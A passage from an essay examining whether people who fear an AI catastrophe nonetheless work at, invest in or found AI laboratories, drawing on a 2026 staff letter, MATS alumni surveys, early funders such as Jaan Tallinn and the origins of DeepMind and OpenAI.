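| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Even if all 1,324 signers in August had worked for these three companies, they would have been only 5% of the staff. The share among researchers is probably higher, because the LinkedIn figures include sales, legal and office staff. Some of those staff signed too, including a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic.

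The share who signed is a poor estimate of the share who worry. Some signers were not very worried. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said the current pace was not yet dangerous but called having the option to slow down "a no-brainer". Other employees may have been too worried to sign such a cautious letter. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard lecture, accused the letter of "softpedaling" the danger. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, so fear of an employer's reaction may have kept others from signing.

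The list shows that worry extends beyond safety teams. At least five signers worked at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model and a clear example of capabilities work. One of them, David Clyde, wrote of feeling "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Most signers gave no job title or only a general one such as "member of technical staff", so the list cannot show how many do capabilities work.

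Anthropic's staff signed the letter at three times the rate of OpenAI's. Worried people may prefer to work at Anthropic, which presents itself as the company most concerned with safety. But Anthropic's chief executive and several other founders signed near the top of the list, which may have made signing feel safer, or even expected. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, but its chief executive was not among the prominent signers. Separating these explanations would require knowing what employees thought before they joined.

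### Why staff stay and why they leave

Six weeks after the letter, Jacob Coxon, one of its signers, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first".

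Two Anthropic employees who lead safety teams backed parts of this account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with its developers' intentions. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. At Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

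These estimates are well above the 2023 median of 5%. Hubinger's also covers a narrower event, since the 2023 question set no deadline and counted permanent loss of power as well as extinction. But according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% estimate inside a laboratory can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who says 10% for that reason may not feel much fear.

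Nobody appears to have published a survey showing what share of laboratory staff agree with Hubinger. Marks wrote that concern increases with seniority. If so, this may be because senior staff know more about the newest models, joined when these companies were small and attracted people with strong views on AI, or have less to lose by speaking out. The letter doesn't settle whether Marks is right, because its organisers may have concentrated on recruiting prominent signers, as thezvi thinks they did.

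Staff give several reasons for continuing to build AI. Marks makes a race argument, citing commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, but also supports binding rules that would slow all companies. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, who signed the July letter, chose a career in safety because AI could go "very well or very badly for humanity".

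Staff may give other reasons in private. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers at frontier laboratories off the record and described their motives to the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026. Some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, and some thought it would come whatever anyone did. Others wanted to secure their own future before AI created a "permanent underclass" of people without valuable work. A few preferred a world run by AI.

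Personal fear of joining an underclass draws people towards building AI, while worry about catastrophe could push the same person away from it. If researchers surveyed laboratory staff and asked only how worried they were about AI, the answers would mix the two worries and might show no link with the staff's work.

Coxon and Marks agree that companies are racing because they don't trust their rivals, yet Coxon left and Marks stayed. A worried person who believes companies are racing still has to judge whether their own presence helps. Marks leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, while Coxon was making models more capable. This difference may have made it easier for Marks to justify staying, though two people are too few to test the idea.

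Public statements also don't show what persuaded people to take the job. Someone who joined for the salary and the interesting problems may find the race argument convincing only later, when friends ask how they can work there. Coxon hints at this in the post, asking colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Similarly, someone who left for several reasons may stress the most serious one in public.

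Resignations and letters also attract attention out of proportion to their number. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, while thousands of colleagues kept working and said nothing. People who feared AI so much that they never applied to a laboratory are missing from all these accounts. The answer can also change over time for one person. Coxon, who was worried throughout, was building AI in July but had stopped by mid-September.

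### Where safety trainees go

The career records of people who trained as safety researchers are less dependent on who chooses to speak out. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. In its 2024 survey, 72 alumni, or 46%, replied:

- 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, which tries to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is not aligned.
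- 29% were doing alignment research independently.
- 1.4%, a single person, worked on capabilities.

The rest did other things, such as postdoctoral research on unrelated topics.

People apply to MATS because they want to do safety research, so most of them presumably worry about AI. If worry generally drew people into capabilities work, we would expect more than one person in 72 to be doing it. But applicants have already decided to respond to the danger by working on safety, and MATS selects them partly for that. The result is therefore weak evidence about worried programmers who have never considered a career in safety.

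Alumni who took capabilities jobs may also have been less willing to tell a safety programme. Two more alumni had chosen capabilities jobs but first answered in September 2024, too late for the main results. Based on the response rate, about 85 alumni did not answer in time. If 10% of them worked on capabilities, the true share among all alumni would be about 6%, which is still low.

The answer changes far more if safety work inside a laboratory counts as building AI. When a reader asked about this, MATS replied that alumni on safety teams at the companies training the largest models had generally chosen "alignment/control". About 35 of the 72 alumni chose that option, but MATS did not report how many of them worked at such companies. The table shows what different definitions of building AI would imply.

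| What counts as building AI | Alumni who build AI | Share of the 72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities work only | 1 | 1.4% |
| Also safety work at a laboratory, if a third of the 35 work at one | 13 | 18% |
| Also safety work at a laboratory, if all 35 work at one | 36 | 50% |

These worried people build AI quite often if safety work counts as building it, and almost never if it doesn't. Safety work should count if the question is whether worried people are willing to work for the companies they worry about. If the question is whether they help make AI more capable, only safety work that does so should count.

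One alumnus who was about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic had a mix of motives. They hoped to do useful alignment research and inform the company's safety policies. They also wanted engineering experience at a frontier laboratory, a stronger CV and some savings. An engineer who wasn't worried about AI risk might give the last three reasons for taking a job in capabilities.

Later figures do not narrow the range, because they do not separate AI laboratories from other employers. MATS reported in 2025 that 80% of alumni who had finished before that year worked on AI safety or security. More than 200 were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but that total also includes people at the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several non-profit research groups.

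Another survey of alumni, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS tabulates the results for 106 of them by programme. Read literally, the table puts about 95% of these people at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier laboratories, so at least three-quarters would have to be at both. That makes sense only if a safety team at a laboratory counts as a safety organisation, or if the columns include past jobs. The table does not define its categories, so neither figure can be used as the share of alumni who work at a laboratory. MATS also warns that alumni who were doing well were more likely to take part.

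Even a perfect record of MATS alumni would cover only one route into the field. By autumn 2025, MATS had trained about 450 people in three and a half years. LinkedIn lists 26,259 people at the three companies, and if 5% of them feared a catastrophe while doing capabilities work, that would be about 1,300 people. So worried people who build AI could be common even though hardly any safety trainees do capabilities work.

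### Students and the choice of a career

Worry may have its largest effect on people who are still choosing a career, since a student can avoid AI without giving up a salary or years of experience. Sun thinks social standing matters a lot at this stage. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become an insult for people who want to slow AI down, while founders gain status by promising to automate all human labour. Sun argues that this steers impressionable young people away from safety careers, though less so from technical safety research, because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the danger.

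If Sun is right, two equally worried students might choose different careers because one of them has friends who mock caution. Worry would then predict careers better at some universities than at others. But Sun's evidence consists of conversations within the AI industry, and people there may know little about students who chose not to join it.

Fear for one's own future, as distinct from fear of extinction, may also affect whether someone builds AI. Sun asked laboratory researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left. A student who hears this could avoid programming because AI may take over the work, or study machine learning because it seems to offer the last good jobs.

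The long-term study of computer science students outlined earlier would be the best test, but researchers could answer a narrower question sooner using MATS's records. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. Researchers could compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed out, five years later, to see whether the training changes how many worried people end up in capabilities work. This comparison could not show the effect of worry itself, because both groups presumably worry.

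### Builders and comparable outsiders

The general public is a poor comparison group for people who build AI, though it is the group with the most data. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents to a September poll saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. This doesn't necessarily mean the public is more worried than the researchers of 2023, half of whom gave a probability of 5% or more, because a person might call anything from 5% to 50% a moderate risk, and three years of rapid progress separate the two surveys. Most people also could not get a research job at a frontier laboratory, whatever they thought of AI.

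Suppose that a survey did ask laboratory staff and similar people outside the same question. If *b* is the share of builders who worry and *p* is the share of everyone with similar skills who worry, then a worried person's chance of being a builder, divided by an unworried person's chance, is

*b*/(1 − *b*) ÷ *p*/(1 − *p*).

The share of laboratory staff who worry doesn't show whether worried people are more likely to work at a laboratory, unless we also know the share among people with similar skills. If 30% of staff worried, compared with 20% of people with similar skills, worried people would be about 1.7 times as likely as unworried people to work at a laboratory. If 40% of people with similar skills worried, worried people would be about 0.64 times as likely.

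Safety teams complicate the comparison because laboratories staff them with people who already worry. A hypothetical laboratory might have 100 safety researchers, 90% of whom worry, and 900 other technical staff, 25% of whom worry, so that 31.5% of its staff worry overall. If 30% of people with similar skills worry, worried people would be 1.07 times as likely as others to work at the laboratory, but only 0.78 times as likely to do the other technical work, which makes its models more capable.

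Researchers therefore still need to compare capabilities staff with similarly skilled people outside the laboratories, by asking both groups the same question in the same month. The outside group should include machine-learning engineers in other industries, applicants the laboratories rejected and people who declined an offer. Those who declined would be especially informative because they could certainly have had the job. Laboratories know who they are and could pay an independent survey firm to contact them.

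Ideally, the survey would reach people when they apply, before the work has changed their views. A new employee may become more worried after seeing an unreleased model, or less worried after a year among calm colleagues. The survey should also ask how powerful applicants expect AI to become, because that expectation is a likely confounder here too.

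## Investment and grant records: do worried people fund AI?

Some wealthy people who feared a catastrophe from AI funded the early work of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. There is good evidence that one of them, the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, feared this before he funded AI. The evidence on other funders, from private savers to large companies, is much weaker, because financial records rarely include the funder's fears.

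### Safety-minded investors and donors

The table lists the best-known cases in which funders who saw advanced AI as a grave danger gave money to a company or lab building it.

| Funder | Recipient and date | Amount | Share | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind, before 2014 | Not public | About 1% of the company | Google bought DeepMind in 2014 |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, March 2017 | $30 million over three years | About 23% of all donations to OpenAI | A grant, so no shares; a board seat until 2021 |
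| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic, May 2021 | Not public; he led a $124 million round | Not public | Reportedly worth about $18 billion |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic, May 2021 | Not public; part of the same round | Not public | Reportedly moved to a non-profit vehicle in 2025 |
| FTX | Anthropic, April 2022 | About $500 million of a $580 million round | About 86% of the round | FTX's bankruptcy estate sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |

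Tallinn, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Skype, worried about AI risk before he invested in AI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he was a sceptic until March 2009, when he had a four-hour meeting with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Months before Tallinn backed Anthropic, Fortune (2020) described him as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat to humanity.

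He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He bought DeepMind shares in the second and third funding rounds and served on its board. Google reportedly paid between $400 million and $650 million for the company, so his 1% would have been worth roughly $4 million to $6.5 million.

Accounts differ on how the Anthropic investment began. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021, while Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. If Tallinn made the first move, his worry led him to seek out an AI company, but if Amodei did, it may only have made Tallinn willing to invest.

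Tallinn behaved more like someone buying influence than someone hedging. A mission hedger, who wants money for safety work if AI advances quickly, could buy shares in any successful AI company and ignore how it was run. Tallinn chose the company he thought most careful, and argued that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, should have a board seat because he shared Tallinn's worries. Although Tallinn welcomed a company focused on safety, he had doubts from the start and called its creation "proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up.

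Whether money like Tallinn's displaces other money depends on what the company could have raised without it. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and careless investors would have supplied $80 million of it. A careful investor who provides the full $100 million displaces $80 million and adds $20 million to AI development. If the careless investors then put half of their $80 million into a rival AI company, the careful investor has added $60 million to the field in total. A well-known lead investor can also attract careless investors who would otherwise have stayed out, which adds their money instead of displacing it.

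By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the AI companies he had funded did not sign it. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful of the laboratories, but doubted that anyone should be building the systems they were working on.

Tallinn's position has since hardened. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people fail to keep AI under control, and that using AI to build more AI has to stop (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). His stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*).

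The BBC also noted that some people see dire predictions as product hype, and calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. Hype seems an unlikely motive for Tallinn, since a halt to training could cost him billions. But his proposal would let companies keep selling their current models, so a moratorium could also protect Anthropic from new competitors.

### Open Philanthropy and FTX

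Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it announced the OpenAI grant, it said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and later said the seat was meant to help with governance at a crucial early stage. He left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic.

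The grant bought no shares, so neither profit nor hedging can explain it, but personal ties might. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. People who worried about AI were a small circle in 2017, and they may have funded OpenAI partly because they knew and trusted the people there. Knowing AI researchers would then be a confounder, since it could make a donor both worry about AI and fund it.

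FTX's investment in Anthropic is the hardest case to interpret. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, and his grant programme, the FTX Future Fund, listed AI among its main concerns. But he also placed large bets on many companies unrelated to AI, and much of the money belonged to FTX's customers. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The investment is therefore poor evidence of how worried people spend their own money.

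The FTX estate sold its stake of about 8% in Anthropic in two parts. Roughly two-thirds of the shares sold for $884 million, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives as the price of the whole stake, and a second sale in 2024 brought in about $450 million more. If the estate had kept all its shares and later share issues had diluted the 8% to 3%, the stake would have been worth $45 billion at Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026.

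These cases cannot show whether worried rich people are more likely than other rich people to fund AI, because worried millionaires who turned down the same opportunities rarely make the news. They do show that people can worry intensely about extinction and still fund a frontier laboratory. These funders mostly said they did so to have influence.

### How much the early money mattered

Safety-minded investors' funding was tiny compared with all investment in AI. Private investment in AI worldwide was about $93.5 billion in 2021, according to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. Anthropic's first funding round was 0.13% of that, and its second, led by Bankman-Fried, was about 0.6% of the 2022 total.

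The money was large for the organisations that received it. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy could have paid for about a third of its work. The same grant would have covered 2% of the roughly $442 million that DeepMind, by then part of Google, spent that year. Anthropic's first round was its only outside investment at the time.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic in all. The first two rounds raised $704 million, or 0.5% of that. Amazon alone has invested about $8 billion since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), more than 11 times the total of those two rounds.

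A million dollars invested early can still matter more than a billion invested late, because a company that can't raise its first round never gets to raise later ones. If no one else would have funded Anthropic, it exists because of its early investors. Otherwise, they sped it up by however long it would have needed to find the same money elsewhere. If that was six months, they brought its first models forward by at most about six months, and the whole field by less, because OpenAI and Google were building similar models anyway.

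Nobody can observe which of these is true. Google had invested $300 million by early 2023, but by then Anthropic had a chatbot and an experienced staff, so the investment is weak evidence of who would have backed a handful of researchers in 2021. But Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, joined the first round, which suggests that Anthropic could attract at least some money from outside the circle of safety donors.

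Owning Anthropic shares doesn't show that an investor is worried about AI, because investors with no known fear of AI also bought them. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of shares after the IPO (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Sound Ventures, co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, multiplied its money by 16 (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*). Anyone who bought early would now look shrewd, whatever their reason for investing.

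### What Anthropic's filings show

A company that sells shares to the US public must publish a registration statement naming its directors, its top executives and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Tallinn's reported $18 billion stake is about 1.2% of Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so these rules would not require the company to name him. Researchers who look for worried investors in such filings will miss most of them.

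Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Together, the two amounts exceed all the money the company has raised.

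The founders' pledges are not binding (Kanchwala, *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told ABC News that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". It is also unclear how much would go to AI safety, since charities for global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and one founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children.

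The pledges also don't show that the founders are mission hedging. The founders received their shares for starting the company, so they never chose AI shares over other investments for their charitable money. Their choices once they are free to sell will be more informative. A founder who wants steady funds for charity should sell and diversify, because a 50% fall in the share price would cut the $112 billion to $56 billion. A mission hedger would accept that risk, since a fall would probably mean that safety work was less urgent. But a founder might also keep the shares because they expect the price to rise.

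Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore have little formal power, which weakens the case for keeping shares to influence the company but doesn't affect the case for keeping them as a mission hedge.

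### Private investors who fear AI

People who worry about AI catastrophe have argued for years on internet forums about what to do with their savings. Many say they own shares in chipmakers and large technology companies. One well-known contributor had about half of their share portfolio in AI companies, mostly chipmakers, because they thought the market underestimated AI. An AI enthusiast could give the same reason, since it is based on how powerful AI seems.

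Others ignore the possibility of extinction when they invest, as the hedging model predicts, and plan for futures in which people survive and AI companies grow very rich.

People who favor holding AI shares say selling them would be very costly. Suppose AI companies grow from 5% of a stock index to half of it, while all other companies lose half their value. For every $100 in the index, the other companies fall from $95 to $47.50, and the AI companies rise from $5 to $47.50. An investor who put $100 in AI shares ends up with $950, one who put it in the whole index has $95, and one who avoided AI has $50. Even the index investor ends up with 90% less than the AI investor.

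The main objection is a conflict of interest, which critics also see in mission hedging. People who own AI shares have a reason to delay supporting a pause until they have sold them. Some propose holding the shares in a charitable fund so that the donor cannot profit personally. Critics reply that people who want to give away a billion dollars still have a motive to see AI companies succeed.

A few investors who share this fear reach the opposite conclusion. If humanity's best chance is that AI progress stalls, a donor might want assets that do well when AI shares crash, so they have money to spend during the extra years a stall would provide.

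The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who really expect AI to cause disaster should bet that the stock market will fall. There are strong reasons not to. A sudden catastrophe would leave no time to collect, and AI could make share prices soar until shortly before it. Waiting is also expensive. One participant in the debate found that a fund designed to gain from market turmoil had lost 90% of its value in about five years. So the lack of such bets doesn't prove that people's fears are insincere.

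None of this shows what worried investors typically do. People who join an online debate about AI shares are likely to be worried about AI, interested in investing or both, which is the same selection problem as in the invented newsletter survey. People also tend to mention their successful trades. No well-known survey links worry about AI to people's portfolios. A bank or pension provider could ask a random sample of customers about job loss, extinction and AI's future abilities and, with their permission, match the answers to their accounts.

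### Company leaders and their firms

In June 2023 the Yale School of Management polled 119 chief executives at an online meeting, and 42% thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years (8% chose five years and 34% chose ten). The other 58% said it could never happen and they were not worried.

The poll measures belief in a possibility, so an executive who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly say that AI has the potential to destroy humanity. Asked another question at the same meeting, 42% said that people overstated the danger of an AI catastrophe. With 119 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and these executives had chosen to attend.

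Without knowing what each executive's company spent on AI, we can't tell whether worry predicted funding. Large companies were increasing their AI budgets in those years, so many of the 42% probably approved such spending. The worried executives may still have approved smaller or larger increases than their unworried peers. Chief executives also have less freedom than private donors, because their boards can replace them if they fall behind competitors.

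Companies' annual reports provide more evidence, because US law requires listed companies to describe their main business risks. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a material risk from AI in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common risks involved reputation and cybersecurity. Spending on AI also rose steeply over this period, so a simple comparison would show that companies reporting more AI risk spend more on AI.

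Comparing AI spending between companies that do and don't report AI risks would reveal little about worry, because spending itself leads to disclosure. A bank that gives customers a chatbot must warn investors that the chatbot may give bad advice, whereas a bank without one has no such risk to disclose. Lawyers also encourage companies to list every conceivable danger, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they knew about. A better study would follow the same companies over several years and test whether those that reported new AI risks later spent less on AI than similar companies that didn't.

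Disclosures can also understate worry. Anthropic's chief executive and hundreds of its employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI research. Yet Mowshowitz, who writes online as thezvi, finds that the company mentions existential risk only briefly in its filing and plays down the danger. Investors would learn more from the filing about the danger of falling behind, since Anthropic tells them it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed in using AI to improve AI.

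### Fear in share prices

Early in 2026, many investors acted on a fear of AI, though not a fear of extinction. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that shares in software companies fell to a third below their recent peak as investors began to think AI might do the work these companies charge for. IBM's share price dropped 13% in one day. A widely read scenario from Citrini Research, in which AI replaces white-collar workers and consumer spending collapses, helped set off the selling.

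These investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm. They could have done this while keeping or buying shares in AI companies, so worry about AI's economic effects doesn't necessarily reduce investment in AI.

Experts were mostly unsure whether the sellers were right. The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance professors whether they agreed that an AI productivity boom over five years would substantially lower the value of companies with many white-collar staff. With answers weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed.

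### What interest rates can reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation, to detect expectations of much larger effects from AI. They made the argument in a January 2023 essay and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

People who expect to be far richer or dead in a few years have little reason to save now, and those who expect to be richer may want to borrow against their future wealth. Either expectation reduces lending and increases demand for loans, so it should raise long-term real interest rates. Those rates were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within the next few decades.

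The standard model of saving shows how large the effect could be. Let *g* be next year's growth in what people consume, *p* the chance of extinction during the year and *β* a measure of patience, here 0.99. With the log utility used earlier for the hedging example, the real interest rate *r* satisfies

1 + *r* = (1 + *g*) ÷ (*β* × (1 − *p*)).

When growth is uncertain, 1 ÷ (1 + *g*) has to be averaged over the possibilities. Some invented expectations give these rates:

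| Expected for next year | Real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1% growth, no risk of extinction | 2.0% |
| 1% growth, 1% chance of extinction | 3.1% |
| 1% growth, 10% chance of extinction | 13.4% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 1% | 4.3% |
| 30% growth for certain | 31.3% |

Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds roughly one percentage point to the real interest rate. Chow and colleagues also found that real rates tended to be higher in countries where forecasters expected faster growth.

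The real yield on ten-year US government bonds averaged about 1.3% in January 2023. It reached about 2.5% that October, then stayed mostly between 1.5% and 2.3% in 2024 and 2025. Central bank policy and government borrowing could explain a rise of that size even if AI had no effect. These yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that extinction or explosive growth was a few years away.

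Interest rates are easier to reconcile with moderate worry. The lower limit of Evan Hubinger's estimate, a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, comes to about 1% a year. If every investor expected that, the real interest rate would be only about one percentage point higher. Economists could easily miss that difference among the other influences on rates.

The argument also assumes that people who foresee upheaval can move the market. If they own a small part of the world's wealth, prices will mostly reflect what everyone else thinks. They could bet that bond prices will fall, but they would benefit only if other investors came to share their view while there was still time to spend the winnings.

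Fear can also push interest rates down by making people save more. A worker who expects AI to take their job has reason to save, as does someone who believes that only people with capital will prosper afterwards. Households that expected an AI breakthrough to leave them poorer, as in Chen's model, would also want to save. Rates could therefore be low even if many people were worried about their own prospects.

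High interest rates would also be ambiguous, because both hope of rapid growth and fear of extinction raise them. Rates are therefore a better measure of whether investors expect extremely powerful AI soon than of whether they fear it.

Asking savers directly would avoid that problem. In 1993, Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod reported from a survey of individual Americans that people who had come to see nuclear war as less likely tended to save more. A similar survey could ask the same people each year how likely they think AI is to cause extinction, how rich they expect to be and how much they save. If they saved less after coming to see extinction as more likely, while their expected income stayed the same, fear of AI would be a plausible cause.

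## Case histories: laboratories founded by people who feared AI

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had founders who had written about AI's dangers, and each took money from funders worried about AI. The best evidence of the founders' motives is what they said before they had a company to defend. To judge the effects of their fear, we also need to know when each laboratory advanced the frontier and how much later someone else would have made the same advance. Nobody can directly observe that delay, which is called the laboratory's counterfactual acceleration.

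### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ends with a warning that people should prepare for superintelligent machines long before they seem close. In a 2011 interview, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. When asked how likely extinction was soon after human-level AI arrived, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said nobody had a good estimate.

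In the same interview, Legg described "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" in trying to make AI safe before creating it, because researchers did not yet know how human-level AI would work. Someone who believes this can think AI very dangerous and still see building it as part of making it safe. Legg also thought companies and governments might one day panic in secret and start an arms race.

It is less clear that fear motivated Hassabis, who had wanted to build general AI since he was young. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, recounts that Hassabis met Legg at a lecture on AI safety. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders insisted on a ban on weapons work and an independent committee to oversee any AGI. Fear clearly influenced the terms of the sale, but ambition may have been enough reason for Hassabis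 to start the company.

The terms did not last. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

DeepMind first advanced the frontier in 2013, with a program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, roughly ten years earlier than many experts had expected. Others would probably have taken some years longer, since Facebook's Go program was much weaker at the time. But three researchers in Toronto, not DeepMind, started the wider boom in neural networks with a program for recognising images in 2012, and Google had set up its own research group, Google Brain, in 2011.

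### OpenAI

In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He asked governments to regulate its development and to fund safety research.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not", he wrote, and in that case it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reprinted in *OpenAI Email Archives*, is a plain statement of race reasoning, written before OpenAI opened that December. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". His plan from that November, which OpenAI has published, was to require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

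These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its purpose as a charity. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the court never ruled on anyone's motives. At trial, Musk and Altman each had an interest in appearing to be the true defender of OpenAI's mission, which Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes as the central fight of the case. The emails from 2015 are therefore better evidence than the testimony. They are still imperfect evidence, because Altman was trying to recruit a rich man who had publicly called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. But Altman had also expressed the same fear on his public blog.

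Musk feared particular people as well as machines. He told the court that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Digitpatrox, Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and opened a dinner about AI by asking whether Hassabis was evil. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought the company's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

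OpenAI's founders thus had two fears, which call for different responses. A second laboratory helps if the danger is that one company will control AGI, but it adds another source of risk if the danger is that nobody will be able to. The founders faced this problem within weeks. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and Musk agreed.

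In 2017 the founders' fear of a monopoly extended to Musk, one of their own. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Outsiders can't be certain of Altman's motives from a handful of emails when his closest colleagues were unsure of them after two years.

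Money seems to have mattered less to some of the early researchers. Brockman told Musk in 2016 that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some stock, and that Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. But being part of something important can attract people as strongly as fear can, and the founders became rich. Brockman told the court that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

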